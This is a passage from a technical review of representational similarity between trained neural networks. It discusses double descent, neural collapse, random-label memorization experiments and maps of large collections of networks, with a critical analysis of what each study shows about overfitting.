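| Different data, different starts | bias | V_start + V_data + V_both |

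V_both is part of the scatter in every row, so networks at the threshold should disagree with one another if they differ in their data, their initialization or both. This corrects the linear model with fixed features, which predicted that networks trained on the same data would be identical at the threshold.

Far past the threshold, V_start and V_both approach zero as width grows. Very wide networks trained on the same data should therefore make the same predictions, including the same errors. Wide networks trained on different data should still differ by V_data, which includes the noise variance that more width can't remove.

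One can check this with an ensemble, without measuring any distances. Averaging the predictions of K networks trained on the same data gives a squared error of S² + E²/K, apart from noise in the test labels. The error of a large ensemble therefore estimates the shared part, S², and the improvement over a single network estimates the scatter, E².

d'Ascoli and colleagues tried this with five-layer networks and a simplified version of CIFAR-10. They kept ten numbers per image and asked only whether its class number was odd or even. When they scaled the networks' outputs so as to keep training nearly lazy, the error of single networks peaked at about 30 units per layer, and the error of an ensemble of 20 was roughly flat from there on, as the theory predicts. With a weaker scaling, which let the weights move further, the ensemble's error dipped near the threshold and rose beyond it. The theory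 is therefore a less reliable guide to the shared part in ordinary networks, whose weights move a good deal in training.

The prediction about width seems to carry over to ordinary networks. Kornblith and colleagues reported in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that wider layers have more similar representations across random starts, as measured by CKA on CIFAR-10 test images. Doimo (2025) describes a possible reason in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*. In sufficiently wide image networks, the units of the last hidden layer split into groups that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. A large enough random subset of the units can fit the training set. Such a network resembles an average of several narrower ones, so two such wide networks would agree more closely. But Doimo found these redundant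 groups only in regularized networks with zero training error, so a network that overfits for lack of regularization may not have them.

### Two networks trained on separate data

The random-features model has a hidden layer that never learns. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) calculates how similar learned hidden layers are when two networks train on separate samples of the same problem. Labels follow y = w*·x + ε, where w* contains the true weights, x contains d independent, normally distributed numbers, and ε is random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. Each network has two layers and no nonlinearity, so it computes W₂W₁x. Each network trains on its own n inputs, with separate noise, by gradient descent from small random weights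 until it reaches the lowest possible training error.

Since W₂W₁ is a single weight vector, each network performs a linear regression, but its hidden layer could take many forms. Small starting weights remove most of this freedom. The first layer ends up with rank one, so all hidden units respond to the same weighted sum z·x and differ only in strength. The hidden layer then effectively computes one number per input, and comparing two networks only requires the correlation ρ between their vectors z.

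At the end of training, z is proportional to the true weights plus an error. In each principal direction of the training inputs, the error is the label noise divided by √λ, where λ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. When n is close to d, some values of λ are close to zero, and the error swamps the signal. Umar and Laio averaged over the known distribution of λ for large random data sets and obtained, with α = n/d as before,

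ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1

ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1

The theorem gives the correlations in the table below for an SNR of 5. The other two columns follow from the minimum-norm solution, or from ordinary least squares when α is above 1. The test error is in units of the noise variance, so no model can get below 1.

| Examples per dimension, α | Correlation ρ | Share of squared departure in common | Test error |
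|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 88% | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 36% | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | under 1% | 10.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | none | 11.0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | none | 2.0 |

The correlation between networks trained on separate samples falls to zero at α = 1, the threshold where the test error diverges. The low correlation at α = 0.1 is misleading as a measure of similarity because it reflects only what the networks learned. Both have learned so little that they depart from the true function in nearly the same way.

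The proof assumes that the first layer is rank-one, which earlier work on linear networks supports, and that both training sets have the same principal directions. The second assumption can't hold exactly for separate samples when α is below 1. If it did, the sum in the derivation would give SNR/(SNR + 1/(1 − α)), without the factor α in front, which at α = 0.5 is 0.71 instead of 0.36. The stated formula is still correct for separate samples, because two random sets of directions overlap by a fraction α on average, and the minimum-norm solution gives the same result without the assumption. In simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden units, averaged over 50 runs, the measured similarity agreed with the theory.

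The larger number applies to networks that share their inputs but have different label noise. At α = 0.5 and an SNR of 5, the correlation is therefore 0.36 for separate samples, 0.71 for the same inputs with fresh noise and 1 for identical data. All these networks fit their training labels exactly and have the same expected test error. The theorem covers only separate samples, so it provides no direct evidence about networks overfitted to the same data.

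Umar and Laio report similarity as conditional copula entropy (CCE), which measures how much an input's nearest neighbour in one representation reveals about the distance between the two in the other. It is zero if the neighbour reveals nothing. In the linear case,

CCE = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ²

For small correlations, the CCE is roughly ρ⁴/4, so it falls off quickly. A correlation of 0.83 gives a CCE of 0.25, but a correlation of 0.33 gives only 0.003. Networks can therefore be moderately similar even where the curve looks like zero.

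Umar and Laio also ran the experiment with nonlinear networks, which had 20 hidden units with ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero). The test error peaked where the number of examples roughly equaled the number of weights, 4,000. Alignment had a sharp minimum near the same place but, unlike in the linear case, did not drop to zero, so even networks at the threshold shared some structure. Cleaner labels gave higher alignment on both sides of the minimum.

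Umar and Laio also tested real images by training pairs of small convolutional networks on non-overlapping parts of CIFAR-10, with between 100 and 25,000 images each, and replacing some of the labels with random ones. Alignment between the last hidden layers was again lowest near the threshold, and it was lower with more label noise. Fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly. Both members of a CIFAR-10 pair started from the same weights, so this experiment belongs in the second row of the table of groups, while the ten copies that Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained on the same data belong in the first. In both experiments, the networks were least alike around the threshold, as one would expect if V_both dominates there.

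Better alignment does not always mean better accuracy. In the table for an SNR of 5, networks at α = 0.1 have about half the test error of those at α = 1.1 but a much lower correlation. Umar and Laio show the same by comparing SNRs. When their linear networks had more examples than dimensions, alignment rose with the SNR but test error did not change. With very few examples, alignment and error both rose with the SNR. Comparisons across SNRs depend on the units in which error is measured, however. The error formula contains the variance of the true weights, so if the noise stays the same, a stronger signal leaves a larger unlearned remainder. Relative to the strength of the signal, the error falls as the SNR rises. The comparison between α = 0.1 and α = 1.1 avoids this problem because the SNR is the same in both.

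Umar and Laio did train networks on the same data, but with two different designs, a linear and a ReLU network for each data set. The linear network had the lower test error in nearly every case. Yet neighbours in the ReLU network's hidden layer predicted neighbours in the linear network's hidden layer better than the reverse. They conclude that the less accurate network had the more informative representation. This is perhaps less surprising than it sounds, since a linear network's hidden layer in effect holds a single number per input, which can hardly predict a richer representation.

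### Neural collapse

Overfitted deep classifiers appear to resemble one another in the geometry of their last hidden layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of image networks on seven standard image collections and continued long after the training error had practically reached zero. The last hidden layer approached the same arrangement across networks and collections. The activations for all training images of a class shrank towards a single point, the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, became equally long, with equal angles between them. For C classes, the cosine of the angle is −1/(C − 1), which gives an angle of about 96 degrees for ten classes. This shape is a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for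 four.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) explains why so many networks end up at the simplex. It treats the last-layer activations as free variables, on the assumption that a large network can give each training image any activations at all. The simplex is then the only optimal arrangement, up to rotation and scale, for the usual classification loss with a penalty on large values, provided that each class has the same number of images and there are at least as many units as classes. There are no other local minima in which training could get stuck. The argument uses the images' labels but not the images themselves. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the optimality result to the architectures in its title.

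If the labels alone determine the arrangement, random labels should produce it too. The 2021 study replaced all CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained perceptrons and ResNet18 networks of various widths. The networks wide enough to memorize the labels collapsed into the same simplex, with each random class at its own corner.

In a fully collapsed ten-class network, the inner product between two training images' centred activations has one value if their labels match and −1/9 of that value if they don't. CKA compares these inner products and ignores scale and rotation, so any two collapsed networks trained on the same labels have a CKA of 1, even if one generalizes well and the other badly. The expected CKA between a memorizing network and one trained on true labels, or between two networks trained on different random labels, is 9/(n − 1) for n images, or about 0.0002 for 50,000.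 A map of networks based on the last hidden layer and the training images would therefore group them by their training labels and show nothing about overfitting.

The conclusion also holds for networks trained with squared error. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, show that with this loss the uncentred class means can be at right angles to one another instead of forming a simplex, depending on how strongly training penalizes the final layer's constant terms. But CKA subtracts the mean, which turns vectors of equal length at right angles into a simplex.

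Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy improve as neural collapse progressed and suggested that collapse helps networks generalize. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected that collapse on the training set is separate from collapse on new data. In their experiments, the activations for test images did not collapse. They also pointed out that requiring every test image to collapse to its correct class mean is too strict, since a network trained on only ten images would then have to classify all new images as well as possible. With more training data, activations tended to collapse more on test images and less on training images.

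The random-label networks show that collapse on the training set doesn't ensure good predictions. In a less extreme case from the 2021 study, three optimization methods all led to collapse on the true labels, but to notably different test accuracy. The link between collapse and generalization depends on the data. Wu and Mondelli (2025) took the data into account in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* and proved for a three-layer network that the shrinking of each class to a point and a vanishing test error occur together if the classes are well separated.

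Collapse is never complete in practice, and the small differences that remain within a class can affect some similarity measures. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet18 on the merged labels. The activations collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. Yang and colleagues used these to reconstruct ten classes without the original labels, and a simple classifier trained on the result got about 93% of the test images right. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data. Neighbour overlap depends on such small differences, since nearly all of an image's neighbours in a collapsed layer belong to its own class. Two networks could therefore have a CKA near 1 on the training images but quite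 different neighbours for the same image.

The degree of collapse also varies between networks with the same training accuracy. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) shows that the training loss and the spread within classes settle on different time scales, so a network stopped soon after it first fits its data may look different from one trained for much longer. Hui and colleagues found that training images kept a noticeable spread in some networks, including VGG on CIFAR-10. Language models are further from the ideal case. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the conditions for collapse include having no more classes than the layer's dimension plus one and having the same label for near-identical inputs. A model that predicts the next word usually has far more possible words than dimensions, and the same text can continue in many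 ways.

Earlier layers are less uniform than the last one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared networks trained on true and on random labels, including a perceptron and a VGG network. The inner layers had low rank with true labels, meaning they passed on only a few directions of their input, and much higher rank with random labels. Networks whose last layers have the same simplex can therefore compute it differently in their earlier layers, and networks that memorize have more directions in which they can differ from one another.

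## Experiments with randomly labelled data

Training on random labels is an easy way to produce networks that fit their training data perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. It also makes the networks simpler to compare, because if two of them agree on new images more often than chance, the reason cannot be that both are right.

Morcos and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2018. They trained ten networks, each with eleven convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. Five used the true labels, and the other five all used the same set of labels shuffled among the images. All ten reached a training loss near zero. The networks within each group differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data, according to Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018).

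Morcos and colleagues recorded every layer's activations on the training images and averaged each filter's response over all positions in each image. They then calculated the projection-weighted CCA distance at each layer between pairs of generalizing networks, pairs of memorizing networks and mixed pairs.

In the early layers, generalizing and memorizing networks were equally similar, probably because any network that processes photographs needs basic features such as edge detectors. In the later layers, generalizing networks were clearly closer to one another than memorizing networks were, though still well apart. Two memorizing networks were about as far from each other as either was from a generalizing one. At the output, the distances within each group fell almost to zero, because the comparison used training images for which every network in the group had learned the same labels.

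The result depended on the similarity measure. Cosine and Euclidean distance, which compare layers unit by unit, did not reveal the difference between the groups. Unweighted CCA showed the broad pattern but did not show that generalizing networks become more alike in the last two layers.

### Equal distances and the shared offset

Google Research took the result to mean that there are many ways to memorize the training data and fewer ways to learn something that generalizes. Morcos and colleagues likewise concluded that the memorizing networks were as diverse as networks trained on entirely different labels. The memorizing networks were not purely scattered, however, because they would then have been further from one another than from the generalizing ones.

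If D is the distance both between two memorizing networks and between a memorizing and a generalizing network, and G is the distance between two generalizing networks, the earlier calculation of the shared offset gives S² = (D² − G²)/2. The offset is above zero whenever G is smaller than D, as Morcos and colleagues found it to be. If G is half of D, the offset makes up 43% of the memorizing networks' squared departure from the generalizing ones, and if G is 80% of D, it makes up 26%. These shares are only illustrations, since projection-weighted CCA is not a Euclidean distance. If it behaves more like a squared distance, as 1 − CKA does, the shares fall to 33% and 17%.

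However, an offset of this kind need not consist of common errors. If memorizing networks guessed independently among ten classes, any two of them would disagree on 90% of the test images, and each would also disagree with a perfect network on 90%. The calculation would then attribute half of the squared departure to the shared offset, even though the networks share only a lack of the right answers and have no errors in common beyond chance.

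To find out whether memorizing networks share something of their own, we need to compare their distance from each other with their distance from the good networks. If they kept part of the good networks' structure and had nothing else in common, they would be closer to the good networks than to each other. Shared features of their own would make them closer to each other. We would expect equal distances if the memorizing networks had lost everything the good ones share, but also if the two effects cancelled out.

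The experiment used only one set of shuffled labels, so it can't distinguish the effect of memorizing in general from the effect of memorizing those particular labels. Giving each network its own shuffle would have separated the two. The length of training may also matter. After 100 passes through the data, the memorizing networks had presumably not reached full neural collapse, which would have made their last hidden layers nearly identical on the training images.

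### Disagreement on new images

Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison on test images. The outputs of the generalizing networks were again similar, though not identical. Those of the memorizing networks were not similar, even though these networks had learned the same answers for 50,000 training images.

In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) reached the same conclusion with a different method, and summarised it as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize". They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and four with random labels. Each set contained two VGG11 networks with different random initialisations, a larger VGG13 and a ResNet32. All eight networks reached 100% training accuracy.

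Gu and Tresp generated images that one network, a VGG11, strongly assigned to a given class, instead of using test photographs. Changing pixels directly to raise the class score tends to produce unnatural images, to which other networks may respond unpredictably. They therefore trained a generator on CIFAR-10 to turn 100 random numbers into a plausible small photograph, and adjusted those numbers instead. For each class, they used 100 random starting points and made 1,000 adjustments from each.

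The other networks then received the same images. The distance between the reference network f¹ and another network f² is

Dist(f¹, f²) = (1/C) Σⱼ KL(f¹(xⱼ) ‖ f²(xⱼ))

where C is the number of classes, xⱼ is an image generated for class j, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), between the two networks' class probabilities p and q. If both networks are 99% sure that an image shows a ship, the divergence is zero. If the second network is instead 99% sure that it shows a bird, with the remaining 1% on ship, and the first has its remaining 1% on bird, the divergence is about 4.5.

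The distances were very small for true labels, even between different architectures, and large for random labels, even between the two copies of VGG11. Adding weight decay or data augmentation to the random-label training made no difference. Gu and Tresp also trained VGG11 from ten random initializations on each kind of label. With true labels, training accuracy rose along nearly the same path in every run, but with random labels the paths differed visibly.

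Gu and Tresp measured every distance from the same reference network, so they had only three distances for each kind of label, and an unusual reference network would have raised all three. They did not compare memorizing networks with generalizing ones, so their data can't be used to detect an offset. The generated images also make agreement more likely among the networks trained on true labels. An image that a competent network finds extremely ship-like will usually look like a ship, and other competent networks will recognize it. On ordinary test photographs, where the VGG11 trained on true labels was right 83.73% of the time, networks can disagree more than "one way to learn" suggests.

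Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, provide a larger and more recent test. They trained 20 networks with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 on one fixed set of random labels, and 20 on images of random pixels. The networks in each group differed only in their starting weights. To measure disagreement, Attri and Guth used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

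JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

where pₘ contains network m's class probabilities for an image, p̄ is the average over the M networks, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. On their scale, H is 0 for complete certainty and 10 for equal probabilities on all ten classes. The JSD is 0 if all networks give the same probabilities, and 10 if every network is certain but their answers are spread evenly over the classes.

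The networks trained on true labels disagreed little on training or test images. Those trained on random labels diverged on the training images while memorizing them, then converged almost completely. On test images, they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. They therefore cannot all have been giving each new image the label of the most similar training image while judging similarity in the same way, because they would then have agreed on the new images too.

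Some agreement may remain among networks trained on photographs with random labels. Attri and Guth compared the test results with a reference curve for 20 networks that choose their preferred class independently and at random. For fully confident networks, the reference is about 8.9 rather than 10, because 20 random choices rarely spread evenly over ten classes. The networks trained on random pixels followed the curve closely, but those trained on photographs with random labels stayed below it, which suggests that their choices were not entirely independent. The shared tendency can't be strong, though, because Attri and Guth found that the predicted labels for test images were uniformly distributed across random starts. They also caution that the curve is not a test of independence.

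### What memorizing networks share

A network that memorizes random labels still learns something about the images, even though the labels contain no information about them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that, after this training, the first-layer weights have the same principal directions as the inputs, on average over many runs. These directions are the axes along which the inputs vary independently, such as overall brightness or a left-to-right gradient in patches of photographs. The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that the starting weights favour no direction.

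The proof uses symmetry. Flipping the sign of the inputs along one principal direction doesn't change the distribution of the inputs, the starting weights or the random labels, so it can't change the distribution of the trained weights either. But the flip reverses the sign of any correlation between the weights along that direction and the weights along another, so this correlation must be zero. The argument holds for any learning rate and any network whose first layer takes weighted sums of the inputs.

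How strongly the weights vary along each direction remains an open question. In experiments, as the variation of the inputs along a direction increased, the variation of the weights first rose and then fell. Maennel and colleagues suggest that the network learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary more, but that training restrains the strongest directions because they would otherwise dominate the rest.

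The alignment held closely for networks trained on CIFAR-10, even though real photographs do not follow a normal distribution. It could also speed up later training. In some settings, a VGG16 network that had memorized random labels for 20,000 images then learned 25,000 other images faster than a new network, even after Maennel and colleagues had scaled its weights back to their original size. When they replaced the learned first-layer filters of a simpler network with random ones drawn with the same covariances, the network kept almost all of the benefit. The benefit therefore came from statistics that every run shares rather than from the particular filters of one run. Calculating filters for three layers directly from the images, without any training on random labels, raised test accuracy after 100 training steps from 31% to 40%.

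Memorizing networks thus have a common component, which lies in the covariances of their first-layer weights. At least for a wide layer, these covariances determine how similarly the layer responds to any two images, so a measure such as CKA can detect the common component. Comparing the weights directly would not reveal it, because they average to zero over many runs and so have no shared offset.

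Good networks also have this component. Maennel and colleagues observed the same alignment in networks trained on true labels, since a patch of three by three pixels contains almost no information about what the whole photograph shows. In xᵢ = g + s + eᵢ, the component therefore belongs to g, the centre of the good networks, rather than to the offset s. This would explain why the early layers were equally similar in both groups in the experiment by Morcos and colleagues.

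Early layers may also look alike because they have barely changed. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and used CKA to compare each layer with its own state before training. The more random the labels were, the less the layers changed, especially the early ones. The last layer was enough to memorize a few randomly labelled images, but with more images the earlier layers changed too. They did not compare different networks, but two layers of the same design that stay close to their random starting state could well remain similar.

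The training times that Attri and Guth measured also suggest that memorizing some images makes it easier to memorize others. Networks needed about a + b/n passes through the data to get 95% of the training labels right, where n is the number of images. With random labels, a was 34.7 and b was about 75,000, which gives roughly 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. Larger sets also involve more weight updates per pass, but with random labels the number of passes still fell when Attri and Guth kept the updates per pass roughly constant. The effect also appeared with random pixels, so it doesn't depend on edges or textures. It isn't known whether the same thing makes memorizing easier in different runs.

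### Partly random labels

Training on a mixture of true and random labels is closer to ordinary overfitting, because the networks can learn real patterns as well as memorize random labels. Gu and Tresp found that the distance between networks grew gradually with the share of random labels. Umar and Laio saw the same tendency in the hidden layers of networks trained on separate data.

The hidden layers of such networks contain much more information about the true classes than their predictions do. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained several architectures with between 20% and 100% of the labels randomized. For each layer and label, they took the activations of the training images with that label, correct or not, and found the directions that accounted for 99% of the variance. They then assigned each test image to the class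 whose directions made the smallest angle with the image's activations. With one exception, in at least one layer this method was significantly more accurate than the network itself. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it more than doubled the test accuracy in the best case.

A follow-up by Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, traced this hidden ability through training. When only some labels were random, this ability mostly rose with the network's test accuracy early on. Then, as the network memorized the wrong labels, its test accuracy fell sharply, but the accuracy obtained from the best hidden layers usually fell less and levelled off higher. In many cases, replacing the last layer's weights with ones calculated from the hidden activations improved the network's predictions without further training.

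The true classes are the same for every network, so the networks probably share any structure their hidden layers keep from those classes. But networks that generalise well would share it too. Some of it doesn't come from training, since Ketha and Ramaswamy's method was well above chance on networks with random starting weights.

Umar and colleagues compared hidden layers directly and found that, in very wide networks, layers trained with moderately noisy labels and layers trained with clean labels could be predicted almost fully from each other. These noisy-label networks differ from the clean-label ones mainly in their final output.

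Memorizing completely random labels can make a hidden layer less useful than leaving it untrained. Umar and colleagues trained classifiers for handwritten digits on three kinds of hidden layer: one learned from true labels, one learned from random labels and one with untrained random weights. The untrained layer consistently gave better test accuracy than the one learned from random labels. Maennel and colleagues, by contrast, observed faster learning after training on random labels. The two results may be compatible, because Maennel and colleagues let the whole network continue training on the new labels, so the early layers could help even if the later ones had become too specialized. They also found settings in which memorizing random labels slowed later learning.

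CKA's perfect score in the ReSi benchmark also came from image networks trained on only partly random labels. Klabunde and colleagues trained some image networks on fully random labels but left them out of the test, which compared groups with 0%, 50% and 75% of the labels randomized. On new photographs, the last hidden layers of two networks trained with 75% random labels were more similar than those of one such network and one trained on true labels. Networks with the same level of label noise therefore appear to share some structure of their own. If they had merely lost part of the structure found in networks trained on true labels, they would have resembled those networks more than each other.

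What these networks have in common may have little to do with which images they misjudge. A much cruder measure, the length of a layer's average activation, separated the three groups just as well, so the level of noise evidently changes broad properties of the layer. Projection-weighted CCA, the measure that Morcos and colleagues used, separated the groups less cleanly than CKA did. The apparent conflict between the two studies may therefore come partly from their different measures and partly from one study using training images and the other using new images.

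### Width and learning rate

Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained only on true labels, which bears more directly on ordinary overfitting. They trained groups of five networks at widths from a quarter to seven times the standard size and calculated the average distance between the networks in each group. To keep the comparison fair, they always used 128 randomly chosen filters from the last layer. The average distance fell from about 0.47 for the narrowest networks to about 0.28 for the widest. Before training, the narrowest and widest networks differed much less, at 0.67 and 0.63, so most of the effect came from learning.

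Across these groups, networks with lower test accuracy differed more from one another, with a correlation of −0.96 between distance and test accuracy. To the extent that narrow and wide networks fit their training images equally well, lower test accuracy means a larger generalization gap, so the more overfitted networks differed more from one another. Morcos and colleagues calculated the distance from training images alone and suggested that it could predict test accuracy without a validation set.

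The correlation is limited evidence of a causal link between similarity and accuracy, because the networks also differed in width. Theory predicts that extra width reduces the variation between networks trained from different random starts, and width also tends to improve accuracy, so width could explain both. Comparing networks of the same width that overfit to different degrees would be a better test. Morcos and colleagues also compared networks only with others of the same width, so it remains unknown how much the narrow networks differ from the wide ones in the same way.

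The last experiment with image networks used 200 networks of the same design, trained on true labels with different random starts and learning rates. Based on the distances between their eighth layers, the networks fell into five distinct groups, one of them far from the other four. The groups corresponded to the learning rates, although all the networks had reached similar training loss and many had similar test accuracy. Earlier work had found the same five groups by switching off filters one after another and plotting each network's robustness to this against its generalization error.

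Here the networks form separate groups according to their training recipe, rather than scattering at random or gathering in one region. A difference in learning rate, like one in architecture, could therefore be mistaken for an effect of overfitting.

### How well random labels stand in for overfitting

Some evidence suggests that ordinary networks memorize in a similar way. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with correct labels only. It also assigned each training image a random label and trained a single extra layer to predict that label from the network's activations. By the end of training, this layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. It could not fit them when the network still had its random starting weights, and it predicted almost none of them from the activations after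 the network's first layer. So the later layers of a network trained on correct labels encode individual training images. This does not mean the network is overfitted, since a network can recognize individual images and still predict well.

A network that memorizes random labels, unlike an ordinary overfitted network, has learned no real link between images and labels that could constrain its response to a new image. The digit experiments by Umar and colleagues show that its hidden layers can even become worse than untrained ones. Moderate label noise, by contrast, barely damages the hidden layers of wide networks. Results at 100% noise are therefore a poor guide to the hidden layers of networks that overfit true labels.

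Random labels on a large training set also limit the most plausible cause of shared errors, accidental patterns such as the grey skies behind most of the ships. Suppose that 10% of all photographs have a grey sky. Of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a given random label, about 500 will have one, give or take 21, so a grey sky is almost useless for predicting the label. In a small training set with only 50 ships, about five will have a grey sky, give or take two. A share of 6% or 14% would therefore be unremarkable, and every network trained on that set would be exposed to the same misleading pattern.

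When all 50,000 images have random labels, there are few easy false cues that different networks would all learn. These experiments therefore probably overstate how much networks' errors differ when the overfitting is caused by too little data.

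## Maps of large collections of trained networks

Most random-label experiments compare a few networks at a time. Other researchers have trained hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings and plotted each one as a point on a map, usually coloured by test accuracy. Such a map could show whether overfitted networks cluster together, but only if they can be distinguished from networks that have low test accuracy for other reasons.

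### Three sets of 200 networks

Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, trained three sets of 200 networks. The first set consisted of perceptrons trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and the second of simple convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The third consisted of ResNet-9 networks that had already learned CIFAR-10 and were trained for two more passes through the data. All networks in a set started from the same weights. Each set had one network for every combination of eight learning rates, five values of momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next) and five values of weight decay.

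To compare the networks, Abel and colleagues ran the same 100 test images through all of them and recorded the activations of a hidden layer. If the activations for images i and j lie a distance dᵢⱼ apart, the pair gets the weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.5

Dividing each row of the table of weights by its sum gives the diffusion matrix P. Its entries are the probabilities that a random walker at one image hops to another, and they are highest for images the network represents similarly. The distance between two networks is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries of their matrices. Every matrix is 100 by 100, so the layers can differ in width. PHATE then turns these distances into a map.

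The accurate networks occupied contiguous regions of the maps. To measure how tightly they clustered, Abel and colleagues divided the average map distance between the most accurate MNIST perceptrons by the average distance between all 200. A ratio of 1 would mean that the accurate networks were no closer together, on average, than the full set. The researchers also calculated this ratio for maps built from three simpler kinds of distance.

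| Basis of the map | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion matrices | 0.079 | 0.135 | 0.137 |
| Distances between activations | 0.235 | 0.445 | 0.475 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.179 | 0.226 | 0.331 |
| Weights | 0.372 | 0.532 | 0.550 |

They also grouped the 100 images into ten clusters according to each network's activations and compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. Abel and colleagues sorted the networks into bands three percentage points of accuracy wide and averaged the ARI over the pairs in each band. The average was higher in more accurate bands. A linear fit of average ARI against accuracy had an r² of 0.60 for the ResNets, 0.52 for the convolutional networks and 0.97 for the perceptrons. They concluded that accurate networks resemble one another, while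 moderate and poor ones diverge.

### Why the low scorers scored low

Abel and colleagues report only test accuracy, so one can't calculate the generalization gap of any network on their maps, but one can estimate it for the MNIST perceptrons. The accurate ones got about 97% of the test digits right, so their gap is at most about three points. One of the inaccurate ones got 10% right, no better than guessing. A network that had fitted the correctly labeled training digits would do far better on new digits, so this one almost certainly failed to learn.

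The training settings make such failures likely. With momentum m, the effective step size is roughly the learning rate divided by 1 − m, and it ranged from 0.002 to 3 across each set. The smallest steps may leave a network undertrained, and the largest can make training unstable. In ordinary gradient descent, the strongest weight decay combined with the highest learning rate shrinks every weight by 3% per update, and momentum adds to the effect. A network whose weights shrink that fast can hardly encode the details of its training images, so it underfits. Some of the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 may well have overfitted, but nobody can identify them without their training accuracy.

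Failed networks also affect the figure of 0.079, because they raise the average distance used to normalize it. Suppose that 180 working networks all lie 1 unit apart and that 20 failed ones lie together, 10 units from the rest. The average over all pairs is then about 2.6, so any ten working networks have a normalized distance of 0.38 without being unusually close to one another. The figure also describes distances on the PHATE map, which can differ considerably from distances between the networks themselves.

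The diffusion matrix is also sensitive to the scale of the activations. With σ = 0.5, two images whose activations lie 2 units apart get a weight of only 0.0003. If a network spreads all its images that far apart, the walker almost always stays where it is, and the matrix is nearly the same however the images are arranged. Two networks with large activations could therefore appear almost identical. Abel and colleagues found that in accurate networks the classes were further apart and each class was more spread out, so scale may explain part of their closeness, but not all of it, because these networks were also close on the map based on nearest neighbours, which ignores scale. A failed network that gives every image the same activations has a matrix in which every entry is 0.01. All networks that fail in this way have the same matrix, so they would cluster rather than scatter.

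The comparison of groupings doesn't depend on scale, but any two accurate networks will score as similar, because both group the images almost exactly by their true classes. Suppose each network puts some images into random clusters, independently of the other. The ARI between the two is then roughly the product of their ARIs with the true classes, which is 0.81 if both are 0.9 and 0.16 if both are 0.4. Agreement would therefore rise with accuracy even if networks shared no errors beyond chance. An ARI well above this product would mean that weak networks share errors, but Abel and colleagues did not make that comparison.

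All the networks in a set also had the same starting weights and training data, so they differed only because of their training settings. On the maps of ResNets and convolutional networks, both accuracy and learning rate changed gradually across the map. The accurate region may therefore be a region of similar learning rates, like the five groups that Morcos and colleagues found. In another set of 200 MNIST perceptrons, with random layer widths, the width of the second hidden layer also changed gradually across the map. Separating accuracy from the settings would require several random starts for each combination of settings.

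The maps show that networks trained with suitable settings end up alike, and that networks trained with a wide range of unsuitable settings, many of which probably prevent learning, are less similar. They therefore do not show that overfitted networks become dissimilar.

### Vision models trained on different images

Huh and colleagues mapped 78 vision models in arguing for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They tested how well a simple classifier performed 19 image tasks using each model's representation, and counted a task as solved if the result was at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. They then took 1,000 photographs of places and measured how much each photograph's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between models.

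Huh and colleagues found that models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. On a UMAP plot, the capable models lay close together, while the weak ones were spread out.

The make-up of the collection suggests why the weak models were weak. Seventeen were vision transformers of various sizes, trained by well-known methods such as classifying ImageNet photographs or matching pictures to captions. One was an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights. The other 60 were ResNets trained without labels to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image. Four of these were trained on ImageNet or photographs of places, and 56 on other image sets, many of them synthetic.

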